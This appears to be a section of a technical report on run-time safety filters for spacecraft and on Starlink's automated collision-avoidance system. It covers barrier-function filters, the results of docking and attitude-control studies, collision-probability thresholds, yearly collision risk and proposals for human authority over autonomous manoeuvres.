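At 0.9 m/s, the right-hand side is $0.1 \times 0.19 / 1.8 - 0.01 \approx 0.0006$. If the controller commands a closing acceleration of 0.01 m/s², the filter cuts it to about 0.0006 m/s². The table shows the filter's output for the same command at other speeds, all at a distance of 50 metres.

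| Closing speed (m/s) | Margin $h$ (m²/s²) | Highest permitted $u$ (m/s²) | Command sent to the thrusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.0125 | 0.01, as requested |
| 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.0063 | weaker acceleration, 0.0063 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.0006 | almost no thrust, 0.0006 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | −0.0049 | braking at 0.0049 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.01 | full braking |

By contrast, a switching filter that checked once a second would let the spacecraft at 0.9 m/s accelerate at the full 0.01 m/s² for about five more seconds, then order full braking.

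In this example, the smallest-correction filter always has at least one permitted command available. With full braking, $u = -a$, the first two terms of the condition cancel and leave $\gamma h \geq 0$, which is true everywhere in the safe set. For any new choice of $h$, an engineer has to prove that a permitted command always exists, because the optimisation has no solution when no command meets the conditions.

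The gain determines how early the filter acts. If the controller keeps requesting too much, the filter lets the margin shrink at 10% of its current value per second, so the margin halves about every seven seconds but never reaches zero. With a gain of 1 per second, the filter wouldn't change the request until the spacecraft reached 0.98 m/s. With a gain of 0.01, it would already command nearly full braking at 0.9 m/s.

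All of this assumes that the filter recalculates continuously, but a real computer holds each command until the next check. If it held the permitted 0.0006 m/s² for ten seconds, $h$ would fall slightly below zero and the spacecraft could no longer stop in time. With a check every second, the margin after the first step would still be 0.17.

Engineers can use the smallest correction without a formula for the safe set as well. The filter again simulates the backup controller, and then applies a barrier condition to each point on the simulated path:

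$$\nabla \varphi(x_j)\, D_j\, \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha(\varphi(x_j)) \geq 0$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th point on the path and $\varphi(x_j)$ is the distance from the limit at that point. The matrix $D_j$ gives how far the point would move if the present state changed slightly. Another condition keeps the end of the path inside the backup set. This approach needs the most computation of the four, because the filter has to simulate the path, calculate the matrices and then solve the optimisation problem.

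### The docking comparison

Dunlap and colleagues simulated a 12-kilogram spacecraft that approaches a passive target from 9.85 kilometres away. Its controller heads for the target aggressively and ignores the safety limits. The speed along each axis must stay below 10 m/s, and the total speed must stay below a limit that falls with the distance $r$ in metres:

$$\|v\| \leq 0.2 + 0.0041\,r$$

This allows 4.3 m/s at one kilometre, 0.6 m/s at 100 metres and 0.2 m/s at the moment of contact.

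The spacecraft broke the limits without a filter but stayed within them with any of the four filters. The explicit switching filter held the spacecraft at the edge of the safe set, while the explicit smallest-correction filter acted earlier and kept it from touching the edge. The implicit smallest-correction filter behaved almost identically. The implicit switching filter alternated rapidly between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering.

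| How the filter intervenes | How it recognises a safe state | Needs a backup controller | Relative computation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches controller | Formula | yes | 1.00 |
| Smallest correction | Formula | no | 3.25 |
| Switches controller | Simulates ahead | yes | 11.31 |
| Smallest correction | Simulates ahead | yes | 13.33 |

The times are averages over 100 simulations, divided by the time of the fastest filter. The study doesn't give them in seconds, so they show which filter is faster but not whether any of them would run fast enough on a flight processor. Simulating ahead clearly takes longer than solving the optimisation problem, even though the simulations covered only five seconds. Five seconds of full thrust change this spacecraft's speed by about 0.4 m/s, so the simulated path would usually end long before reaching a parking orbit. Longer simulations would give a stronger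 guarantee but take more time.

The safety evidence consists of plots of one run for each filter. One run is too few to estimate a failure rate, so confidence in the filters has to come mainly from the proof that the speed limits describe a safe set.

In the published proof, Dunlap and colleagues seem to mistakenly compare a force with an acceleration. They require the available thrust to exceed about 0.286 with the study's parameters, and they treat the thrusters' 1 newton as enough. But the required value is an acceleration in m/s², and 1 newton accelerates a 12-kilogram spacecraft at only 0.083 m/s². The limits may still form a safe set, because the proof's worst case has the spacecraft moving at 41 m/s, which the separate limit of 10 m/s per axis forbids. Confirming this would require redoing the proof with that limit included.

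Dunlap and colleagues recommend defining the safe set with a formula whenever engineers can find one. They prefer switching when computing power is scarce. For physical tests and real operations, they prefer making the smallest correction, since this interferes less and handles several simultaneous limits better.

Chattering can wear out thrusters and interrupt other equipment. One remedy is to latch the filter, which keeps the backup controller in charge until the spacecraft meets a set condition or a person releases it. Dunlap and colleagues propose latching only for more serious trouble. Their filter normally returns control as soon as it can. If that isn't enough, or if an operator wants to pause and investigate, the spacecraft latches onto the backup controller and goes to a parking orbit. The last resort is an ordinary safe mode.

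### Several pointing limits at once

A satellite that turns to photograph something must stay within limits on its battery, wheels, temperature and instruments at the same time. In *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, McQuinn, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) built a single filter that makes the smallest correction needed to satisfy all these limits. It corrects the commanded acceleration of three reaction wheels on a simulated satellite about the size of a shoebox.

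How easily a limit fits into a barrier condition depends on how directly the command affects the limited quantity. Accelerating a wheel immediately changes the wheel's speed and the satellite's turning rate. The turning rate then changes where the satellite points, which changes how much sunlight reaches the panels and so how fast the battery charges. If $h$ is the battery charge above its minimum, $dh/dt$ doesn't contain the wheel command, so the ordinary barrier condition can't restrict that command.

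| Limit | Value | How the filter handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning rate | at most 1° per second | ordinary barrier condition |
| Wheel speed | at most 576 radians per second | ordinary barrier condition |
| Sensor's angle from the Sun | at least 40° | higher-order barrier condition |
| Antenna's angle from the Earth | at most 90° | higher-order barrier condition that the filter may relax |
| Temperature of one side | at most 10 °C | reshaped limit, then higher-order condition |
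| Battery energy | at least 1 kilojoule | reshaped limit, then higher-order condition |
| Turning acceleration | at most 2° per second² | restricts the range of commands |
| Wheel acceleration | at most 181.3 radians per second² | restricts the range of commands |

A higher-order barrier condition replaces the original limit with one that the command affects more directly. In the docking example, if $h$ is the distance $d$, then $dh/dt = -v$, which contains no thrust. Engineers can instead require $-v + \gamma d \geq 0$, or $v \leq \gamma d$, which is a speed limit that tightens near the target. Thrust affects speed directly, so an ordinary barrier condition can enforce this limit.

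This method doesn't automatically account for weak thrusters. With a gain of 0.1 per second, the new rule would permit 5 m/s at 50 metres, but a spacecraft that brakes at 0.01 m/s² needs 1,250 metres to stop from that speed. The gain would have to be about 0.014 per second, which limits the speed to 0.7 m/s. Engineers therefore have to check both that the rule is strict enough and that the satellite can obey it.

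The battery needed further changes. When the panels face away from the Sun, a small turn makes no difference to their power, so the mathematics doesn't indicate which way to turn. McQuinn and colleagues solved this by making the required charge depend on the panels' angle:

$$\Psi = E - E_{min} - \delta_2\,\theta_{SI} \geq 0$$

Here $E$ is the stored energy, $\theta_{SI}$ the angle between the panels and the Sun, and $\delta_2$ a constant that engineers tune. The emptier the battery, the more directly the panels have to face the Sun. The modified temperature limit similarly uses the angles of the warm side to the Sun and the Earth.

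None of the limits needed a switch to a backup controller. McQuinn and colleagues considered giving each limit its own monitor and backup controller, but that approach has to prioritize one limit when several are at risk of being violated at once. Their filter instead searches for a command that meets all the conditions.

Sometimes no such command exists. For example, the satellite may be unable to keep its antenna towards the Earth without turning too fast. Engineers can let the filter relax a limit by adding a slack variable $\delta_i$ to its condition:

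$$\min_{u,\,\delta} \ \|u_{des} - u\|^2 + \sum_i p_i\,\delta_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad BC_i(x,u) \geq \delta_i$$

A negative $\delta_i$ permits a violation, and the penalty $p_i$ is so large, for example $10^{12}$, that the filter allows a violation only when no command satisfies every limit. At least one limit must have no slack, or the problem no longer has a unique solution. McQuinn and colleagues gave slack only to the antenna limit, because it was violated most often in their early tests and a satellite needs to communicate with the ground only during scheduled contacts.

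They also repeated a run with the slack on the Sun limit instead. According to their text, the satellite then broke the Sun limit and kept its antenna towards the Earth, as intended. But the caption for the same run lists the antenna and battery limits among those broken. If the caption is right, relaxing the Sun limit didn't protect those two limits.

In one test, a deliberately aggressive controller turned the satellite between two orientations. Without the filter, the satellite exceeded its turning limits within seconds, and its battery fell below the minimum after about 400 seconds. With the filter, it broke only the antenna limit, and only slightly.

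McQuinn and colleagues then ran 5,000 simulations of about 33 minutes each, from random starting states that obeyed every limit. The filter kept the satellite within the limits in 98.32% of them, not counting the antenna limit. The other 84 runs failed, and more than half broke at least two limits. Of the failed runs, 51% broke the Sun limit, 48% broke one wheel's speed limit, 40% broke another wheel's speed limit, and 38% broke the battery limit.

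The simulation included no disturbances or measurement errors, so a filter with a complete proof should have had no failures. The study uses simulation to test whether the filter can always find a command that meets every condition, and evidently it sometimes can't. Failures were more common when a wheel started close to its maximum speed. This makes sense because the simulated satellite can't dump momentum, so slowing the satellite's rotation may require a wheel to spin even faster.

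When the optimisation has no solution, the simulation passes the controller's original command to the wheels. This was fairly harmless in the 5,000 runs because the controller requested nothing. With an aggressive controller, the filter could let through a dangerous command when a correction is most needed. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for such cases, which would have been sensible here.

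The battery result is also optimistic because the simulated Earth never blocks the Sun. The satellite uses 15 watts, so a battery at its 1-kilojoule minimum would be empty after 67 seconds of darkness.

### Allowing for disturbances

Outside forces and imperfect thrusters push a satellite in ways that its equations don't predict exactly. A filter can allow for this if engineers can set bounds on the disturbance. The barrier condition then has to hold for every disturbance within those bounds. Hobbs and colleagues show that if the bounds form a box, or another shape with flat sides, the filter only needs to check the corners.

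In the braking example, suppose an unknown force can accelerate the spacecraft towards the target by up to 0.001 m/s². That leaves only 0.009 m/s² of guaranteed braking, and at 50 metres and 0.9 m/s, the margin falls from 0.19 to 0.09. The filter now commands braking at 0.005 m/s², where before it permitted a slight acceleration. The fastest safe speed at that distance falls from 1.0 to 0.95 m/s.

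In *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022) designed a switching filter that accounts for disturbance torques. It prevents an instrument from pointing into a forbidden cone, such as one around the Sun for a telescope. They first computed a fairly small set of safe states in which the backup controller can hold the satellite against any torque within the assumed bounds. The satellite may leave this set as long as the filter can prove that the backup controller could bring it back.

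At each check, the filter computes every state the satellite could reach if the current command continued for 0.6 seconds and the backup controller then took over for 15 seconds. It encloses the possible states at each moment in a box. If every box avoids the forbidden cone and the last box lies inside the small safe set, the filter passes the command. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

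Abate and colleagues simulate a single system with twice as many variables, whose values give the lower and upper corners of the box, because simulating every possible disturbance would take far too long. The boxes are bigger than the true sets of reachable states, so the filter may reject a harmless command, but it doesn't miss a dangerous state as long as the torques stay within the bounds. Using angular momentum instead of angular velocity as a variable made the boxes much smaller and the filter less restrictive.

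A test at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran the filter on a platform that rotates almost without friction on a cushion of air. A person with a joystick tried to point the platform's laser into a ring about 5.5 metres away, and the filter had to keep the laser out. The design allowed for disturbances of up to 0.02 newton-metres about each axis, which is 4% of the torque the thrusters can produce about the two weaker axes. The filter kept the laser out of the ring throughout the published one-minute record. It computed the 156 boxes for each check in about one millisecond, and the platform took a new command every 100 milliseconds.

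This test is better evidence than an undisturbed simulation because the platform has real thrusters, sensors and friction, but it was short and covered one limit on one platform. The filter's guarantee also no longer holds if a torque exceeds the assumed bounds, for example because a thruster sticks open.

### Filters and shields compared

A shield like Reed and colleagues' needs estimated probabilities, while a filter needs the equations of motion, the limits and the strength of the thrusters or wheels. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) presents software that builds any of the four filter types from these inputs and, for the types that need one, a backup controller. The software automatically calculates the derivatives in the barrier conditions, which removes a common source of mistakes. Engineers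 who want to define the safe set with a formula still have to find the formula and prove that the satellite can always stay inside the set.

| | Shield for flight modes | Safety filter for thrust or torque |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | a choice among a few modes, every few minutes | a continuous command, up to many times a second |
| What engineers must know | the probability of each result of each mode | equations of motion, actuator strength and any bounds on disturbances |
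| Work before launch | many simulations, then the list | a proof of the safe set, or a backup controller and a backup set |
| Work on board | looks up an entry in the list | evaluates a formula, solves an optimisation problem or simulates ahead |
| Guarantee | risk below a chosen limit, as the particular shield defines it | no broken limits, if the model and bounds hold and a safe command always exists |

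The filter's guarantee sounds stronger than a probabilistic shield's because it contains no probability. It is closer to a strict shield's guarantee and has the same weakness when rare disturbances can be very large. A filter that allows for all of them may have no safe set left, and one that ignores them gives no estimate of how often they will occur. A probabilistic shield can at least include rare events in its estimate of risk.

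The two safeguards also predict over different lengths of time. Abate and colleagues' filter predicts 15.6 seconds ahead, which is more than enough for stopping a rotation but too short for determining whether the battery will last through the next eclipse. A filter could in principle simulate the backup controller for a whole orbit, but it would have to repeat that simulation at every check.

A satellite could therefore use both a shield to choose the flight mode and a filter to check the torques within that mode. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar design for unmanned aircraft, in which separate safeguards protect the mission plan, the route and the basic flight controls. But the safeguards can affect each other. For example, if the filter slows a turn towards the Sun to protect the wheels, charging mode collects less energy than the shield's safety model predicts. Engineers would need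 to run the shield's simulations with the filter on, and rerun them whenever they changed the filter.

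## Keeping many manoeuvring satellites apart

A safety filter can keep a spacecraft from hitting a passive target because it can predict where the target will be. Another company's satellite is harder to predict, since its owner may change its course at any time. A good safeguard on each satellite is therefore not enough to keep a large fleet safe. One company already uses software to handle most of this problem.

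### How a Starlink satellite dodges

SpaceX runs more than 11,000 Starlink internet satellites, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). SpaceX (2026) reported 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026 in its half-yearly report to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), or about 1,140 a day, one every 76 seconds. Each satellite makes 36 or 46 of these manoeuvres a year on average, depending on its generation.

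SpaceX doesn't list the steps that lead to a manoeuvre, but its report and press accounts together give a fairly clear outline:

1. SpaceX predicts each satellite's path and publishes updated paths every hour. Some other companies also share predicted paths, with an estimate of the error.
2. Every eight hours, a US military unit, the 19th Space Defense Squadron, compares the paths it has and looks for close approaches.
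3. Software estimates the collision probability of each approach.
4. If the probability is above 3 in 10 million, or the predicted distance is too small, the software orders a manoeuvre.
5. The satellite fires its thruster. According to Infobae's *Así esquiva Starlink la basura espacial* (2026), it doesn't wait to coordinate with the owner of the other object.
6. SpaceX includes the new path in its next hourly update.

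People choose what triggers a manoeuvre and deal with other companies. SpaceX reports that it coordinated with them "hundreds of times" in the six months, well under 1% of the number of manoeuvres. If a risky approach involves a satellite with no listed contact, SpaceX looks for another way to reach the owner. If that fails, it moves its own satellite.

People also decide when to retire a satellite. SpaceX removes satellites from orbit when it forecasts they will become unreliable, because a satellite that has lost its thrusters can't avoid a collision.

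### What the trigger measures

Two objects in orbit usually pass each other at several kilometres a second, so what matters is how far apart they are at the closest point. Let $d$ be the predicted distance there, $\sigma$ the typical error of that prediction, and $R$ the combined radius of the two objects. If the error is the same in every direction and much larger than $R$, the collision probability is roughly

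$$P_c \approx \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The fraction is the probability when the prediction is a direct hit. The exponential shrinks it as the predicted distance grows. For two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres, a satellite would have to move at these distances:

| Typical error $\sigma$ | Moves at 1 in 10,000 if $d$ is below | Moves at 3 in 10 million if $d$ is below |
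|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 163 m | 236 m |
| 100 m | 280 m | 441 m |
| 1,000 m | never | 3,200 m |

SpaceX describes a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 as the industry standard for manoeuvring. Its own threshold is more than 300 times lower, but with a position error of 100 metres, this only increases the predicted miss distance below which a satellite moves from 280 to 441 metres. The number of approaches within a given distance grows roughly with the square of that distance, so the satellite would move only about two and a half times as often.

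The last row of the table is more worrying because, with an error of a kilometre, the probability never reaches 1 in 10,000, even if the two objects seem to be heading straight for each other. A low probability can mean that the objects will miss, or that their positions are too uncertain to tell.

A company can also prevent a necessary manoeuvre by understating its error. Suppose the predicted distance is 300 metres and the true error is 100 metres. The collision probability is about 6 in 100,000, far above Starlink's trigger. If the other company reports an error of 50 metres, the calculated probability drops to 3 in 10 billion and neither satellite moves. SpaceX complains that some companies publish errors that are too small and others publish physically implausible paths.

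The number of manoeuvres isn't a direct measure of danger, because it depends heavily on the trigger. Starlink made about 50,000 manoeuvres in the six months to May 2024, double the number a year earlier. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics, attributed most of the increase to a lower trigger, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX reports Starlink satellites make 275 collision avoidance maneuvers daily*.

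Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) gives 50,666 manoeuvres for the next six months and 144,404 for the six months after that. The fleet didn't triple in half a year, so SpaceX had probably lowered its threshold for manoeuvring again. Altagrove gives 148,696 manoeuvres for the six months to November 2025.

SpaceX's figures for collision avoidance manoeuvres don't quite match. Privett's *Reply To* quotes a securities filing in which the company claims "over 1,000 automated collision avoidance maneuvers per day" for 2025. The company's reports to the FCC give an average of about 800 a day for the year to November 2025.

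### Adding up the risk

A manoeuvre doesn't reduce the risk to zero, because the new path is also a prediction. Lewis estimates that it brings the collision probability down to about one in a million, in an interview that Infobae quotes. If every manoeuvre leaves a probability $p$, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one collision in $n$ manoeuvres is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

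Starlink satellites made over 355,000 manoeuvres in the year to May 2026 (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). By Lewis's figure, that many manoeuvres carry a 30% chance of a collision in a year. Infobae reports that SpaceX expects more than a million manoeuvres a year from 2030, which would raise the chance to 63%.

Both results depend on what "about one in a million" means, and Lewis doesn't present it as either an average or a ceiling. It seems unlikely to be the average under the present rule, because a satellite with a remaining risk of one in a million would still be above the trigger of 3 in 10 million and would have to move again if there was time. The trigger is a more natural ceiling, and the average could be well below it.

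| Average risk left by each manoeuvre | Yearly chance with 355,000 manoeuvres | Yearly chance with a million manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 30% | 63% |
| 3 in 10 million | 10% | 26% |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.5% | 9.5% |

The true figure might therefore be several times lower than 30%, but it still wouldn't be negligible for an event that could scatter debris through a busy orbit.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. Solar activity changes the drag on every satellite in low orbit, so a solar storm can spoil thousands of predictions at once. A software bug could do the same. Correlated errors like these make it more likely that a year has either no collisions or several, but they don't change the expected number of collisions, which is $np$, or about 0.36 a year in the first row of the table.

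The sum also leaves out approaches that never trigger a manoeuvre. Ten million such approaches a year, each with a one-in-100-million risk of collision, would add as much risk as 100,000 manoeuvres that each left a one-in-a-million risk.

Starlink's record is too short to settle the question. The four half-yearly counts since June 2024 add up to about 551,000 manoeuvres. Even if none of these led to a collision, we could only rule out an average risk above about 5 in a million per manoeuvre. At a risk of one in a million, there would be a 58% chance of seeing no collisions. Lewis thinks SpaceX does excellent work but still expects one of its working satellites to be in a collision eventually.

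To keep the yearly chance of a collision below 1% with a million manoeuvres, SpaceX would need an average remaining risk of one in 100 million per manoeuvre. By the formula, a satellite with an error of 100 metres would have to pass only slightly farther from the other object, at 512 metres instead of 441. But the formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which is unreliable for risks this small. At that level, the main danger is probably something the calculation leaves out, such as another satellite changing course without warning.

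The satellites also cannot simply stop dodging if something goes wrong, so safe mode can be a terrible fallback for a whole fleet even though it can be a good one for a single satellite. In a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Multi-Agent Systems in Space*, collected by Zilberstein, Picard and Chien (2026), Reynolds, Cahoy and de Weck cite the CRASH Clock, the Outer Space Institute's estimate of how soon a catastrophic collision could happen in low orbit after a severe loss of control. The estimate was three days in March 2026.

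### Probability and permission

Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, objects to software that moves a satellite solely on the basis of comparing a probability with a threshold. His complaint is that this treats a measurement as an order, not that SpaceX moves its satellites too often. Human judgement still plays a part, but it is hidden in code and settings that people chose months or years earlier.

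Two close approaches with the same collision probability can call for different responses, depending on how old the orbit data is, whether the other satellite can move, whether a crewed spacecraft is nearby, and how much fuel the satellite has left. A manoeuvre also interrupts the satellite's work, and other companies' predictions of its path are wrong until they receive the new one.

Oktenli would divide collision avoidance into three layers. The evidence layer estimates where the objects will be and how uncertain those positions are. The decision layer compares the options and their drawbacks. The authority layer determines which kinds of manoeuvre the software may start by itself, under what conditions, and who can veto a manoeuvre or withdraw the permission.

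He doesn't want a person to approve every small correction, and he admits that requiring this could be dangerous given how fast the satellites move and how many there are. A company could approve small, reversible corrections in advance, within set limits. Larger moves, moves near protected regions and cases where the other side's intentions are unclear would need better evidence, coordination or a new human decision. If the data get old or the models disagree, the software should have less freedom. It could still request new observations or carry out the safest response that people have approved for when data are poor.

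This authority layer would work much like a shield. For example, a company might allow its software to change a satellite's speed by up to 2 centimetres a second if the orbit data are less than eight hours old and the other object is debris. Any other manoeuvre would need a person's approval.

Mediasat's *Starlink satellites dodged collisions over 207,000 times in six months* (2026) credits the three layers and the advance approval to the European Space Agency (ESA), but both are Oktenli's own proposals in the essay. He cites ESA for the narrower points that a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 typically makes several of its teams start preparing a manoeuvre, and that automatic safety systems can interfere with each other unless they communicate their plans precisely.

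The main argument against waiting for approval is that a late manoeuvre costs more. If a satellite changes its speed along its orbit by $\Delta v$, then after a whole number of orbits it has shifted along its path by

$$\Delta y = 3\,\Delta v\,t$$

where $t$ is the time since the manoeuvre. A change of 1 centimetre a second, made one 102-minute orbit before the approach, moves the satellite by about 184 metres. Seven orbits before, or about 12 hours, the same change moves it by nearly 1.3 kilometres. A company that waits until the last orbit therefore needs seven times as much fuel for the same distance.

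Waiting to manoeuvre can also help, because newer measurements often show that the objects will miss each other. Tommaso Sgobba, who heads an international space safety association, told Space.com that satellites often dodge objects that pose no real threat. According to Infobae, he added that these manoeuvres use fuel and shorten the satellites' working lives.

Waiting an hour for human approval adds about 9% to the fuel a manoeuvre needs when the warning comes 12 hours ahead, but roughly doubles the fuel when it comes two hours ahead. A person can therefore reasonably approve a large manoeuvre when there is plenty of warning, but late cases need rules that people have agreed beforehand.

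Nobody could give each of 1,140 manoeuvres a day the attention of several ESA teams. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take one person nine and a half hours and leave no time to weigh the factors Oktenli lists.

His criticism applies less to Starlink's routine than his title suggests, because SpaceX's staff chose the trigger and so in effect approved a whole class of manoeuvres in advance. Outsiders can't see whether that approval has limits, for example on old data or on manoeuvres near a crewed spacecraft. Publishing those limits would answer much of the objection without slowing any manoeuvre.

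### Two safe choices that cause a collision

Suppose satellites A and B are on course to meet at the same height, and each can either stay there or climb 500 metres.

| | B stays | B climbs |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | collision | safe |
| **A climbs** | safe | collision |

Suppose satellite A's software classes a climb as safe on the assumption that satellite B will keep to its published path, and B's software does the same for A. Both satellites climb and meet 500 metres higher up, because each safeguard correctly checked its own satellite's action but used an outdated prediction of the other's path.

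A stricter shield doesn't help. If A's shield accounts for anything B might do, A has no safe action left, because staying fails if B also stays and climbing fails if B also climbs. The satellites need to coordinate their choices. One system can decide for both, they can choose in turn, or their owners can agree beforehand which one moves.

In *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023) simulated one system making decisions for five 12-kilogram satellites as they inspected a passive spacecraft from within a kilometre. The satellites had to stay clear of the spacecraft and each other, limit their speed and keep their sensors away from the Sun. They also had to stay on paths that would avoid collisions for 500 seconds if their thrusters failed.

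In one version, a central filter corrected the thrust of all five satellites together. In the other, each satellite had its own filter, which received the others' positions and velocities but not the commands they were about to carry out.

The rule for keeping two inspectors apart shows why those commands matter. Their centres must stay at least 10 metres apart, so at a distance of $d$ metres they may approach each other no faster than

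$$v \leq \sqrt{4\,a_{max}\,(d-10)}$$

Here $a_{max}$ is the deceleration each satellite can count on, about 0.078 m/s². For one satellite approaching a passive target, the 4 would be a 2, but two inspectors can both brake, so their limit is higher. At 20 metres apart, they can close at up to 1.77 m/s.

If one satellite can't brake fully because another limit restricts its thrust, that speed is no longer safe. With only one satellite braking, they would need 20 metres to stop closing but have only 10, so the highest safe speed would be 1.25 m/s.

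Dunlap and colleagues ran both versions from the same 2,000 random starting positions for 500 seconds. The central filter enforced every limit in every run, while the separate filters failed in 181 runs (9.05%). All the failures came from a rule that an inspector must not have the Sun in its sensor's view if it turned to look at another inspector. Without that rule, the separate filters also succeeded in every run.

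The study therefore shows that separate filters can interfere with each other, but it does not show that they let satellites collide. The test was also fairly gentle, because the controllers requested no thrust in these 2,000 runs. In a single longer run with an aggressive controller, both versions stayed within all the limits.

The researchers handled the fuel limit separately, because a filter that blocked further fuel use couldn't enforce the other limits. They added a switch that sends a satellite to a parking orbit before its fuel allowance runs out. In that orbit, the satellite stays clear of the inspected spacecraft but may break some of the other limits.

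A central filter works for five satellites within a kilometre of each other because they can all send it data and receive its commands in time. A fleet of 10,000 has about 50 million pairs of satellites to keep apart, compared with 10 pairs in a group of five, and its satellites are spread around the planet, often out of contact with any one computer. In their later study of learned inspection policies, Dunlap and colleagues let the filter relax conflicting limits, but the filter still needs the exact position and velocity of every other inspector.

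### Taking turns

Satellites can also avoid conflicts by taking turns to choose their manoeuvres. Stephenson and Schaub built a safeguard that works this way in *Safe, Autonomous Multi-Agent Inspection of Space Objects Leveraging Relative Orbit Dynamics* (2025). They call it a shield, although it adjusts continuous commands as a safety filter does. Their satellites alternate between firing a thruster briefly and drifting. Every pair of satellites has a keep-out zone, a region around one that the other must not enter.

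At the start, all the satellites are drifting on paths that will never enter any keep-out zone. When one of them is due for a new burn, its policy requests a change in velocity $\Delta v$, and the safeguard looks for the smallest correction $\delta v$ that keeps the new path safe:

$$\min_{\delta v}\ \|\delta v\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta v+\delta v\| \leq \Delta v_{max} \ \text{ and no keep-out zone entered}$$

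A solution always exists, because the safeguard can choose $\delta v = -\Delta v$, which cancels the burn and leaves the satellite on its old, safe path. The other satellites don't change course in the meantime, so after the burn every satellite is again on a safe path and the next one can manoeuvre.

The safeguard has to check a path that has no end. In the tests, it checked positions for the first four orbits and required the two satellites, after that, either to repeat the same relative motion or to drift apart permanently. It also adjusted the time between checks so that a satellite couldn't pass through a zone between checks. For example, a satellite 100 metres from a zone and moving at 0.5 m/s needs another check within about 200 seconds.

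Stephenson and Schaub ran 1,000 two-inspector simulations for each combination of policy and safeguard. In each simulation, both inspectors used either a policy trained with one inspector or a policy trained with two.

| Policy | Safeguard | Collisions | Completed the inspection | Average fuel use (m/s) | Average time (orbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | no | 15.0% | 84.9% | 4.70 | 1.74 |
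| Trained alone | yes | 0% | 99.9% | 5.19 | 1.83 |
| Trained together | no | 3.6% | 96.3% | 3.61 | 2.37 |
| Trained together | yes | 0% | 93.3% | 4.18 | 2.97 |

The safeguard prevented every collision, even for the policy that had never encountered a second inspector. It slightly lowered the inspection success rate of the policy trained with other inspectors, because 6.8% of the runs reached the ten-orbit time limit. This is still a good trade-off, since an unfinished inspection can continue later.

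Collisions were so common with the first policy because both satellites ran identical software. They chose nearly the same path to the best-lit side of the object and arrived at about the same time. Such collisions could happen in any fleet where thousands of satellites run one policy, even if that policy is safe for a single satellite.

A thousand runs without a collision can't rule out rare ones. The runs also involved only two inspectors, which could exchange data freely. Above all, the guarantee relies on each satellite starting on a safe path, so that it can always skip its burn. That doesn't work for two satellites already on course to collide, because one of them has to move.

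### When other companies don't share their plans

Taking turns works only if each satellite has the others' current paths. SpaceX told WFTV that Starlink had encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and that only about half of their operators shared flight paths. Over six months, the company recorded about 164,000 close approaches, or about 900 a day, within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre.

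Four hours is half of the military unit's eight-hour screening cycle, so an unannounced manoeuvre can easily fall between two checks. Tracking systems may then lose the satellite for hours or days. Starlink satellites carry equipment that can detect nearby objects, but SpaceX says this can't replace advance notice.

These numbers come from a company that wants its competitors to share more, and WFTV doesn't report how close an approach had to be to count. They show how often Starlink's software may have worked from an outdated path, but the 164,000 approaches weren't necessarily near-collisions.

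Companies can disagree about whether one of them gave notice of a manoeuvre. SpaceX reported that a spacecraft belonging to the Japanese company Astroscale had manoeuvred without notice. According to TechRider's *Starlink a evitat peste 300.000 de coliziuni ale sateliților în 2025*, Astroscale replied that it had announced the manoeuvre and followed Japanese guidelines. A shared system that records who received which plan, and when, would settle such disputes quickly.

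There is another gap after a launch, because the launch checks end before the military unit has catalogued the new satellites. SpaceX says this gap lasts from a day to several weeks. The company releases its own satellites at an altitude of about 300 kilometres, where few others operate, and uploads their predicted paths as soon as it can.

### Who gives way

In most cases, SpaceX moves its own satellites to avoid a collision. When another company's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, the two companies often agree to take responsibility at different times. The other company is responsible for manoeuvring while the approach is still far off, and the Starlink satellite moves later if the risk remains too high. Only one side is supposed to act at any moment, so the satellites shouldn't dodge into each other, and SpaceX has a chance to correct the other company's failure.

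Under this arrangement, if the first satellite moves late or the data on its new path arrive late, Starlink's software might respond to a path the satellite is no longer following.

Outside these agreements, other satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in six months. A rule that Starlink gives way can work while Starlink is by far the largest fleet. Altagrove reports that Amazon and at least two Chinese operators are also building large fleets. Two operators that both insist on making the last move could recreate the problem of A and B at machine speed.

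Agreements with a few satellite owners could prevent many avoidance manoeuvres. SpaceX lists the ten satellites that Starlink avoided most often, seven of which belong to two organisations. Together, the ten caused 13,541 manoeuvres. One of them caused 1,809, about ten a day.

NASA has tested whether satellites can settle such questions without people. Caleb Adams, who leads the agency's distributed spacecraft autonomy project, describes the work in an abstract in the proceedings edited by Zilberstein and colleagues. The work used Starling, a swarm of four satellites, and included a demonstration of traffic coordination "without human intervention". NASA had announced plans to run such tests with Starlink satellites. Adams doesn't give the number of approaches or failures, so the abstract doesn't show how reliable the method is.

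The US Commerce Department is building a civilian warning service, the Traffic Coordination System for Space. According to Oktenli, it had 70 pilot users with more than 11,345 satellites in August 2026. Infobae reports about 16,000 working satellites worldwide, more than 10,000 of them Starlinks. Starlinks therefore presumably make up the large majority of the satellites in the service.

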